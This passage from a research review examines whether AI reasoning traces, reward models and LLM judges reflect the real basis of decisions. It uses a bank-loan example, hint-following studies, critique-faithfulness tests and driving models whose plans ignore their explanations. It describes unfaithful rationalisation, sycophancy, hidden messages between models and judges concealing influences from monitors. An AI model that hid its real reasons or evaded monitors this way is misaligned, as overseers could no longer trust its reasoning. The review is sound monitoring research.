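One reader may do all three on different questions. The readers in these studies were also fairly small. A current frontier model could solve most AIME problems without help, so it would have much less need to copy.

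A reasoning trace can contain everything a reader needs to answer without the reader relying on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls having enough information in the trace sufficiency, and treats reliance on the trace as a separate requirement. It tests a single model by comparing answers based on the prompt alone, the trace alone and both, using attention masks to block the model's access to chosen parts of its input. In a split system, the designer can simply leave the question out of the reader's input, either for a test or permanently.

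### Taking the question away from the reader

Researchers built systems like this before chains of thought were common. In an explain-then-predict pipeline, one model reads the question and writes an explanation, and another model picks an answer based on the explanation. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested pipelines of two small language models on questions that need common sense.

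In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A person explained the right answer by writing, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The second model receives this explanation and the three options, but not the question.

Even with explanations written by people, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.6 to 80.8 percent on one version of the common-sense questions. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the question added only one point, probably because the writers were told to make their explanations self-contained.

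Explanations written by the first model were much worse. The second model got 45.5 percent of the common-sense questions right from them, compared with 53.2 percent from explanations by a model that produced the answer and explanation together. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a model can hardly explain an answer it hasn't chosen, so the first model in a pipeline has to guess the answer implicitly before it writes the explanation.

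Training can make the explanations more complete. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to write traces from which it could answer without the question. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which in this case is the trace. The model reads the question x and writes a trace r of limited length. The software then removes x, and the model predicts the answer y from r. The reward is

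ln π_θ(y | r) − ln π′(y | r′),

where π_θ(y | r) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer after reading its trace, and π′ and r′ are the original model and its trace for the same question. The reward is therefore higher when the new trace makes the correct answer more probable than the old one did. A penalty for straying from the original model's style of writing discourages private codes, which a later section covers.

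Average accuracy across five question sets with Llama 3.1 8B rose from 19.2 to 66.6 percent. A version that could still see the question reached 70.2 percent. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the scores were 55.5 and 68.7 percent. On sums of fifteen numbers, the version without the question did slightly better, scoring 98 percent against 97. This fits Cheng and colleagues' results, since a reader loses the most accuracy from not seeing the question when it could have answered from its own knowledge.

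Viteri and colleagues also damaged the traces by deleting or replacing parts of them. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the version without the question lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the version with it. The difference was 11 points on one set of word problems, about 5 on another and 4 on MMLU. This is expected, because a reader without the question has no other source for the information. On the fifteen-number sums, the two versions were about equally fragile. Each lost roughly half of its correct answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced, so even a reader that could see the numbers to be added relied on the worked steps.

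Even if the reader isn't shown the question, the trace can repeat it. If the reasoner copies the income, the repayments and the postcode into its trace, the reader can ignore the argument and decide from those facts and its own knowledge, despite the strict text bottleneck. This is less of a problem for a monitor than a direct path from the question to the reader would be, because the monitor can at least see the postcode in the trace.

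A reader with no knowledge of its own would close this gap. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates each question into a chain of symbolic steps, which a deterministic program then executes. *Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same idea for logic problems and describes the reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". But the formulation can be wrong without the program detecting it. The translation might leave out an inconvenient fact, or include the conclusion among its premises, in which case the program will just return that conclusion.

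### Rewarding traces that affect the answer

Another option is to still let the reader see the question but reward the reasoner for traces that affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce such traces. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers, and measured two properties of its traces.

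The first, causal importance, comes from cutting the trace off after each token. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer after the first k of T tokens. The score is

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the answer is already just as probable after the first few tokens, the score is close to zero.

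The test for the second property, sufficiency, uses a separate model as the reader. Software deletes the answer from the trace, and this model answers once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace counts as sufficient if the two answers match.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better, so the reasoning had probably contributed little. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added the two scores to the reward, both improved and the model stayed about as accurate.

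Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, used other models as readers while training a reasoner. They cut each trace at 25, 50 and 75 percent of its length, had three readers continue from each point, and rewarded the reasoner whenever a reader reached the reasoner's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

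The test used cases where adding a hint to the prompt changed the model's answer. With the matching reward alone, Qwen3-14B credited the hint about 4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by about 3 points. With a separate round of training on correct answers added, credited hints rose by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8. These improvements are modest, and a reward for being easy to follow could also favour traces that more easily lead readers to a wrong answer.

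Rewards based on damaging the trace have a more basic problem, according to Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*. Cutting a trace short removes information as well as reasoning. A trace that reveals its answer only in the last line will look causally important on such a test, even if the model just copies that line. Their alternative keeps every step and shuffles the order. For a trace s and two shuffled versions s̃₁ and s̃₂, the score is

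F = ℓ(s) − ½[ℓ(s̃₁) + ℓ(s̃₂)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, given the question and the trace. A frozen copy of the model from before training supplies these probabilities. The score therefore measures how much the order matters to a separate reader, and the model in training could gradually come to use its traces differently.

Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with each kind of reward, always alongside a reward for correct answers. The table shows accuracy on logic puzzles and games that were not in the training data, and how often a trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.

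| Reward added to correctness | Accuracy | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Early answering (cuts the trace short) | 34.2% | 4.8% |
| Causal importance (cuts the trace short) | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% |
| Sufficiency | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| CRoS (shuffles the steps) | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Under the two rewards that cut traces short, average length fell from 1,890 tokens to about 350 and 316, and fewer than a third of the traces explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74 percent under CRoS. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave out useful information, which made its answers closer to guesses. Guesses change easily wherever the trace is cut, and the reward counts each change as a sign of causal importance.

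Rewarding a model for changing its answer when mistakes were added to its reasoning also discouraged self-correction, because a model that noticed and corrected a mistake kept its original answer and lost the reward. After this training, signs of self-correction appeared in 12 percent of traces instead of 18 percent. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80 to 31 percent.

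Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had found no such loss of accuracy from their own rewards, using other models and tasks, so the loss may depend on the set-up. But any of these scores could fail as a training target. Monitoring requires traces that contain the reasoning, and a model can often raise its score by making its answer more fragile instead.

CRoS produced the highest rate of sycophancy, which here means adopting the answer that a hint suggests. The rate was 0.218, compared with 0.139 for training on correct answers alone and 0.106 before training. CRoS also made the model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. If the sycophancy rate is the share of answers that a hint changes, multiplying it by the share of unacknowledged hints gives a rough rate of silent influence: about 14 percent with CRoS, 11 percent with training on correct answers alone and 8 percent before training.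 With CRoS, the model acknowledges a larger share of the hints it follows, but it follows so many more that the number of unacknowledged ones may well have gone up.

### Is the reasoning "faithful by construction"?

When the second model is not given the question, the reasoning must contain whatever led that model to its decision. Researchers have therefore called such pipelines faithful by construction. But the first model is given the whole question, and it may have reached an answer before it wrote the reasoning.

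Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, made this objection to an older design, in which one module highlights words in a text and a second classifies the text from those words alone. They imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the first module has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned to highlight words that people would highlight, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed" instead, and the second module classifies the review as negative.

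The second module used only the word "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the result positive. This can happen because the first module highlights "disappointed" only when it has already classified the review as negative, which makes the word a reliable signal for the second module. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a system that predicts, selects and then predicts again, with the first prediction hidden.

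The same thing could happen at the bank. The postcode might lead the reasoner towards refusal, and the reasoner might then write three paragraphs about the missed payments. A reader that sees only those paragraphs declines the loan. If the compliance officer deletes the passage about missed payments and runs the reader again, it may well approve. She would have good evidence that the passage caused the refusal, but she would still be wrong about why the bank turned the applicant down, because the postcode led the reasoner to write the passage.

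The film review is invented, but models do sometimes have an answer before they write any reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal states into words. Each position in a transformer depends only on earlier ones, so an answer that is readable at the question can't have come from the reasoning that follows. In one example, "Canberra" was the top-ranked word at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found, across nine open models, a mismatch like the one in DeepSeek-R1, most often because the model had settled on its answer and kept reasoning.

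Neither finding means that every trace is a justification written afterwards. Viteri and colleagues' argument from the limit on serial steps is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, but much less so for a shallow task such as the loan decision. Their design ensures that the trace is enough to produce the answer, but they don't claim that the trace mirrors the model's internal computation.

Passing traces between models can't show whether the reasoning determined the first model's answer either. A justification written after the fact can guide a second model to that answer just as well as the reasoning that produced it, and perhaps better, because it was written to support an answer already chosen.

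According to Jacovi and Goldberg, ruling out a hidden first decision would require the module that selects the text to summarise it without any access to the final task. They knew of no model that worked this way. The bank's reasoner would have to summarise the file without any indication that the summary was for a loan decision. It could still leave things out, but it couldn't choose them to support a refusal. It also couldn't do much of the reasoning, which is usually its purpose.

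## Do reward models and judges decide on the strength of the reasoning?

Changing the reasoning that a reward model or judge reads usually changes its score or verdict. But part of this effect comes from how complete and fluent the text looks, or from whether its conclusion matches an answer the judge already has. A person checking the argument would not accept it for either reason.

### How a scorer is built and used

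Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the output layer, so that the model produces one number instead of predicting the next token. It reads the finished solution from the beginning, unlike a verifier head attached to the reasoner's own internal states, which the next section covers. For problems with a right answer, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, describe the usual training, which makes up the first two of these steps:

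1. Developers collect questions x with solutions y, and label each solution z = 1 if it is right and z = 0 if it is wrong.
2. They train the model to output r(x, y), an estimate of the probability that the solution is right. The loss for each example is −[z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)], which is large when a wrong solution gets a high score or a right one gets a low score.
3. For a new question, the model reads each of the reasoner's solutions together with the question, and software returns the one with the highest score.

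Cobbe and colleagues used this method on school mathematics problems in 2021. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues applied it to individual steps, with 800,000 human labels that researchers still use.

A step scorer, or process reward model, gives each step a score, so the developer needs a rule to combine the scores into one. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97. The minimum is 0.40 and the product is 0.36, so under either rule the third step gives the whole solution a low score. The average is 0.83, which largely hides the weak step. The product also falls as steps are added, so a solution with twenty steps at 0.95 each also gets 0.36. Some developers instead train the scorer to judge everything up to each step and then use only the last score, as Xu and colleagues did.

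Chat questions often have no single right answer, so developers train the reward model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r(x, y) is the model's score for response y to question x, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one question doesn't affect training. A single score therefore means little on its own. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set a cut-off that kept 30 percent of the responses in one part of a dataset. For five of six reward models, the same cut-off kept 46 to 60 percent of the responses in a related dataset.

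*SLMJury* (2026) compares two common designs for a language-model judge. One answers with a single word and has a limit of ten tokens. The other reasons step by step before giving a verdict and can use up to 8,192 tokens. Developers also train judges of the second kind to write a critique before choosing, and call these generative reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as more accurate and robust than models that output only a number.

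Scorers now have alternatives. A program can check the final answer to many mathematics problems or run the tests for a piece of code, and in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a simple majority vote picked better answers than a large reward model. But tasks without a checkable answer still need a scorer or judge, and step-level feedback is common in training. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) lists seven recent training systems that assign credit to intermediate steps. One of them produced a model that performs at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

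### Scoring a solution without its question

Whether a solution is right depends on the question, so a scorer that checks solutions properly should need to see the question. Xu and colleagues tested this on several reward models by removing the question, the first or last half of the solution, or everything except the final answer. In other runs, they left the solution unchanged and either replaced the question with a different one or changed its numbers.

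Removing the question affected the scores least. Keeping only the final answer affected them much more, and so did changing the numbers in the question, especially on school mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues then measured how often the top-scoring solution was right. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over four sets of mathematics problems. The solutions in the first column of results come from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and those in the other two columns come from a much weaker general model.

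| What the scorer read | Skywork step scorer, 16 solutions | Llama whole-solution scorer, 8 solutions | Llama step scorer, 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Full solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and last half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
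| Wrong question and full solution | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Selection had added only 2.1 points when the scorer could see the question, and removing the question lowered the result from 66.5 to 66.1 percent, a loss of about a fifth of that gain. The two Llama scorers lost 29 and 23 percent of their gains. Most of the gain remained, perhaps because a worked solution tends to repeat the numbers from the question, and a scorer can use them to check the arithmetic.

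Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent and complete, and do not really understand the problem. The missing-question result supports the first claim. The changed numbers are weaker evidence for the second, because changing the numbers in a question makes its correct solution wrong, and a good scorer should react to that. The Llama scorers did slightly worse than no selection when given the wrong question, so they were clearly comparing the solution with the question whenever they had one.

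### Newer reward models

Later tests only partly replicate the result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired chat responses with their own prompts, with other people's prompts and with one generic instruction. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, whether a response was paired with its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. A model's average score for each prompt correlated with human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, but at −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic instruction.

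This is real evidence against what Xu and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Chat responses repeat less of the prompt than mathematics solutions repeat of the question. The correlation also compares responses to different prompts, whereas Xu and colleagues looked at the choice among solutions to the same question.

A reward model can also be sensitive to the prompt without using it well. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on responses that differ in style, using prompts written so that the right choice depends on what the user asked for. The fairly recent Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 70 percent of pairs, compared with 65 percent for an older Skywork model and 50 percent for guessing.

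Whether step scorers decide on the strength of the reasoning seems to vary by model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined two. One failed to penalise solutions to the wrong question and the other failed to penalise invented reasoning, though both ignored harmless rewording. Shihab and colleagues tested five and found that changing how a solution was presented could change its score even when its correctness stayed the same. The scorers had different weaknesses, so good results on ordinary solutions did not guarantee that a scorer would resist these changes.

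### Judges who see the reasoning

Comparing a judge's verdicts on answers with and without the reasoning behind them shows how the reasoning affects its verdicts. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess a small model's answers to factual questions. The model, Qwen3-8B, got only 23 percent of the questions right. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own. The shares below are calculated from the published figures.

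| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge accepted most wrong answers once it saw an argument for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to catch errors, but it also began to reject many right answers, presumably because the small model had reached them by poor reasoning. Rejecting those answers is a mistake if the system only needs the right answer, but a bank may well want to turn down a correct decision that rests on a bad argument.

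Every judge, even the strong ones, accepted more of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers after reading its reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that this happened because its wrong arguments were more plausible.

They also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as a remark about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. In this test, 45 percent of the answers were right. With the irrelevant sentences at the start, GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 49 to 18 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24 to 1 percent. When the sentences came at the end, GPT-4o still approved 39 percent. A human reader might reasonably trust the writer less after such a digression, but would hardly treat it as proof that the answer was wrong.

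Research published in January 2026 also found that reasoning text alone can sway judges that assess AI agents.

### Finding the faulty step

If judges weigh arguments, they should be able to locate the error in a bad one. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step. In each, it replaced a step near the middle with a plausible version that did not follow from the steps before it.

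Mittal and Arike tested three judges on two tasks. In one, the judge saw a single step with everything before it and had to say whether the step followed. In the other, the judge saw the whole solution and had to locate the first error, if there was one. They also ran both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: error detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
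| Single step: false alarms | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: some error reported | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: false alarms | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

When the judges read whole solutions, they reported an error in about nine out of ten faulty ones, but also in 40 to 55 percent of sound ones. The locations they reported were often close but not exact, with 76 to 81 percent within two steps of the real error. When they got the location wrong, they tended to choose too early a step, possibly because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious.

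The judges were worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 percent of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70 percent deleted, the judges' scores still averaged 2.9 to 3.3, while the reference average was 2.2. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores with access to the complete solution, so the size of the gap is approximate. But the judges' scores also matched the reference ranking only weakly, and DeepSeek-V3.1's barely matched it at low deletion rates.

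All three models are now old, and a current one would surely find more of the errors. Omissions may remain a problem for longer, because a judge can compare a faulty step with the text around it but has to work out that a step is missing. In the loan example, a trace that never mentions the two missed payments could look like a complete case for approval.

### Checking the answer instead of the argument

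Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labelled the first false step, if any, in each. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way. Eight models then acted as monitors and looked for errors, a task much like that of a judge deciding whether to accept a solution.

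Yeadon and colleagues scored the monitors on balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the correct answer, the monitors averaged 0.637, and the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.844. When the monitors were given the correct answer, their average rose to 0.796.

That improvement came from checking conclusions. The share of solutions flagged rose by 30 percentage points among those with a wrong answer. It fell by 8 points among the 24 with a right answer and a flawed argument, though with so few cases the true change could be anywhere from a 20-point drop to a 3-point rise. Only two of those 24 had a serious gap in the main argument. Most of the other errors were in side remarks, abandoned attempts or calculations that did not affect the result.

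A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping each solution fixed and changing only the answer the monitor is told is correct. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the flagging rate fell by 66 percentage points compared with supplying the true answer, and by 39 points compared with supplying no answer. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of these solutions when given no answer and 19 percent when given the false one.

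The monitors even passed solutions with errors they could find. In 177 cases, a monitor had identified the exact faulty step when given no reference answer. The monitors then passed the solution in 55 percent of these cases when given a false answer that matched its conclusion, and in 1 percent when given the true answer.

Conversely, when the supplied answer contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83 percent of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error in the middle of the argument where there was none.

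Trusting a reference answer is sensible if the answer is reliable, as Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge. But a judge that already expects a particular answer may do little checking of its own. That expectation could come from a reference in its prompt, and perhaps also from solving the problem itself before it reads the solution. If the bank's judge behaves like these monitors, a credit agency's advice to refuse the loan will make it too lenient on arguments for refusal and lead it to find faults in sound arguments for approval.

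### Causes that are not reasons

A text-reading scorer's verdict depends fairly reliably on the text. The scorer receives only the question and the candidates, and in every experiment above, editing the text changed the result. This differs from the case where a second answering model doesn't use a trace because it can produce the answer without it.

It is less certain which features of the reasoning affect the decision. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) distinguishes qualities that determine how good a response is, such as factual accuracy and relevance, from features that merely correlate with good responses in the training data, such as length and formatting. A reward model can learn either kind, since both help it predict the labels.

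*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs of answers in which the better-looking one was worse. The verdicts agreed with people 46 percent of the time, which is below chance, although the judges' internal states held much better information. Some influences are invisible to a human reader. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski deleted the marker that ends the input, which has no meaning in the text, the penalty for a mismatched prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five reward models that use the marker.

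This makes the winning trace harder for the compliance officer to interpret. The reward model in the loan example gave its highest score to one of the two refusals. That trace may have scored highest because its account of the missed payments was convincing, or because it was longer and had no digressions. To find out which, she would have to edit the trace and score it again. If removing the missed payments barely lowers the score but adding an irrelevant sentence lowers it a lot, the strength of the argument was not the reason the refusal scored highest.

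### Can a monitor read the judge's critique?

A judge's written reasoning is most useful to a monitor if it comes before the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a judge that has to fill in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. The judge decides while filling in the reasoning field, and the verdict field only copies that decision. The reasoning is then a chain of thought for the verdict, with the same strengths and weaknesses as any other.

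Such critiques can be informative. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorts judges' written reasoning by what they did. Some judges derived the result themselves or traced the code. Others repeated a claim from the transcript as though they had checked it, accepted the solver's framing of the problem, or built an explanation for a wrong verdict. On programming problems, 35 to 70 percent of mistaken approvals came from judges that had run only the test cases published in the transcript. A monitor can see from the critique that a judge ran only those tests, without knowing whether the program works.

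Mittal and Arike noticed something similar in o4-mini. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to praise the step in general terms, such as "a valid next step", whereas its correct rejections named a contradiction. Vague approval in a critique is therefore a useful sign that the model may have missed an error.

Critiques are much less reliable at revealing an influence the judge should have ignored. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of responses with made-up labels, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels. Swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first response by 30 percentage points on factual explanations, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. The dates never appeared in the reasons either model gave for these choices.

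Two judges mentioned the dates more often on the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46 percent of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57 percent. On creative writing, these rates fell to 0 and 5 percent, although the dates still shifted the verdicts by about 30 points. A monitor therefore could not have relied on either judge's critiques of stories just because that judge's reasons on factual questions often mentioned the dates.

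This was a hard test for critiques because the output format put the choice before a short reason, so the reason could not have produced the choice. The models are also well behind current ones. A judge that reasons at length before choosing would have more opportunity to mention the label. But ordinary reasoning models also fail to mention hints that changed their answers, so putting the critique first is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

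A judge can also make the correct choice but give a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with those people had written for the same pairs of responses. Three judges chose correctly but gave a flawed critique in between 26 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 44 percent (a 7-billion-parameter reward model) of cases. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number, whereas guessing between two responses is right half the time. The measure is imperfect because another model compared the critiques, and a judge may have a good reason that no annotator wrote down.

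*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order and so can write a verdict before or after the reasons for it. When the researchers fixed a false verdict in advance, the model wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict in 44 percent of cases, but defended it with faulty logic in 37 percent and with invented facts in 13 percent. When no verdict was fixed, the model settled on one early, wrote reasons for it, and then relied on those reasons as it completed the text.

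As a remedy, Wang and colleagues reward a judge for critiques that resemble human ones as well as for correct choices, and both the critiques and the choices improved. This training teaches the judge to give the reasons that people would give, but Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review example shows that a system can do that while deciding on other grounds. This is a problem for a monitor, because checking its critiques against human reasons can't rule out that it decided on other grounds.

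*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes testing a judge by keeping the candidates fixed, changing something that should not matter, and checking that both the verdict and the critique stay the same. This test doesn't depend on how convincing the critique sounds. At the bank, the compliance officer could run the judge on the same eight traces with and without the branch manager's note. If the decision changes, the officer could then check whether the critique mentions the note.

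## What changes when the reader receives internal states instead of text?

When a reader receives the reasoner's internal states, its decision can depend on information that isn't in the written trace. This is true even if the reader isn't given the question, because the states at each position in the trace also carry information from the question. Someone with access to the model can still run experiments on how these states are passed to the reader.

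### Scoring a solution from the reasoner's own states

The reward models in the previous section read every finished solution from the beginning. A verifier head avoids that work by reusing numbers that the reasoner computed while it was writing. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, built one that works as follows:

1. A language model with fixed weights writes several candidate solutions to a problem.
2. Software divides each solution into steps, mostly at line breaks, and keeps the model's hidden state at the end of each step. In the smallest model they used, each state is a list of 2,048 numbers.
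3. A network with two layers and about 2 million parameters processes these states, averages the results and outputs one score.
4. Software returns the solution with the highest score.

To train the head, Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and labelled them right or wrong by their final answers. For each pair of a right and a wrong solution, they used the same loss that developers use for chat reward models, with the right solution as the preferred response. The loss is 0.31 if the right solution scores one point higher than the wrong one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Because the labels cover only the final answer, training doesn't reward the head for detecting a bad argument behind a correct answer.

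The table shows results on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote eight solutions to each problem. The ranking score is the chance that a correct solution scores higher than an incorrect one to the same problem, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the scorer reads | Right answer chosen | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 86.1% | 0.691 |
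| Hidden state at each step, last layer | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| Hidden state at each step, last four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and hidden states | 86.2% | 0.707 |

The text scorer could barely tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was a very weak reader because it started from random values and had to learn to interpret mathematics from the training solutions alone. The hidden states, by contrast, came from a model that was already trained. A text-only reward model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the head on school problems and better on harder ones, especially AIME. Much of the evidence that a solution is wrong is therefore in the text, and a capable enough reader can use it. The head's main advantage is that it needs roughly a hundred-thousandth of the large reward model's computation per solution.

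Li and Zhu also tried the head on models that reason at length before writing a final answer. It worked better when it used only the states from the answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the ranking score was 0.672 with all the states and 0.884 with only those from the answer. Li and Zhu suggest that a state in the middle of the reasoning may reflect a wrong idea that the model is about to abandon. The better version of the head therefore did not directly use states from the reasoning text, which is what a chain-of-thought monitor reads, although the answer's states depend on that text.

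A head can also decide when the reasoning stops. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on hidden states to predict whether the intermediate answers in a trace were correct. It could do so even before the model had fully formulated an answer. Using the probe to decide when to stop saved 24 percent of the tokens without reducing performance. The probe then determines which intermediate answer becomes the final one, and a monitor reading the trace would not see why the reasoning stopped there.

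### The same words with different states

At each position, a language model computes thousands of numbers and then outputs a single token. The numbers may also represent alternatives to that token, or facts from the question that the written reasoning never mentions.

Suppose two loan applications differ only in the postcode, and the bank's reasoner writes the same trace for both. A reader that receives only the trace has no basis for treating the applicants differently, but a verifier head could give them different scores, because the reasoner processed the postcode before writing the trace and its internal states may still contain that information.

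In an ordinary transformer, the prompt and the text so far completely determine the internal states, apart from rounding errors. An auditor can therefore isolate the postcode's effect by feeding the model the same trace twice, once after each version of the file, and comparing the head's scores. Since the trace is the same, any difference must come from the postcode. The bank's compliance officer would need the model's weights to run this test, or a supplier willing to run it for her.

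### Driving a car from cached states

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving system with this kind of hand-off. A vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A separate decoder, which NVIDIA calls the action expert, then plans the car's movement over roughly the next six seconds.

NVIDIA's decoder receives the explanation as cached keys and values instead of text. Each layer of a transformer computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to look up information about earlier ones. Software stores these lists in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The decoder also receives the cached keys and values for the images and the car's motion. It starts with random noise and, in ten steps by default, refines it into 64 pairs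 of numbers for acceleration and curvature.

The explanation is therefore only part of the decoder's input, and the images can influence the plan directly. During training, NVIDIA prevents the decoder's errors from changing the reasoner's weights. This removes one way the reasoner could learn to send hidden messages to the decoder, but it doesn't make the decoder use the explanation.

NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning made the model's actions 37 percent more consistent with its reasoning, and that the system planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that predicts only the car's path. Neither result shows that the written explanation determines what the car does. The model may write that it is slowing for a pedestrian, and the car may slow down, because the explanation and the driving are both based on the same images. Training on explanations may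 also improve the internal states that the decoder uses, regardless of what the model writes on a particular drive.

### Do driving plans follow the written reasoning?

Two studies that tested the connection more directly found little sign of it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) built a large set of driving questions, with reasoning that matched the correct plans, to study models that write their reasoning before they plan. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the navigation instructions and the information about the car's own motion lowered them a lot. During planning, the models' attention also went mainly to those inputs rather than to the reasoning. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

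In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of several models with explanations that called for incompatible manoeuvres. The planned path of Alpamayo-1.5, a later NVIDIA model, stayed the same. OpenREAD's path also stayed the same as long as the model received the camera images.

Ignoring a false explanation can be good driving, such as when the text says the light is green but the camera shows red. But Alpamayo-1.5's path also stayed the same in every test that hid some of its inputs, which is harder to explain as good driving. The experiment used a single scene, so it shows that the plan can be independent of the words, but not how often this happens.

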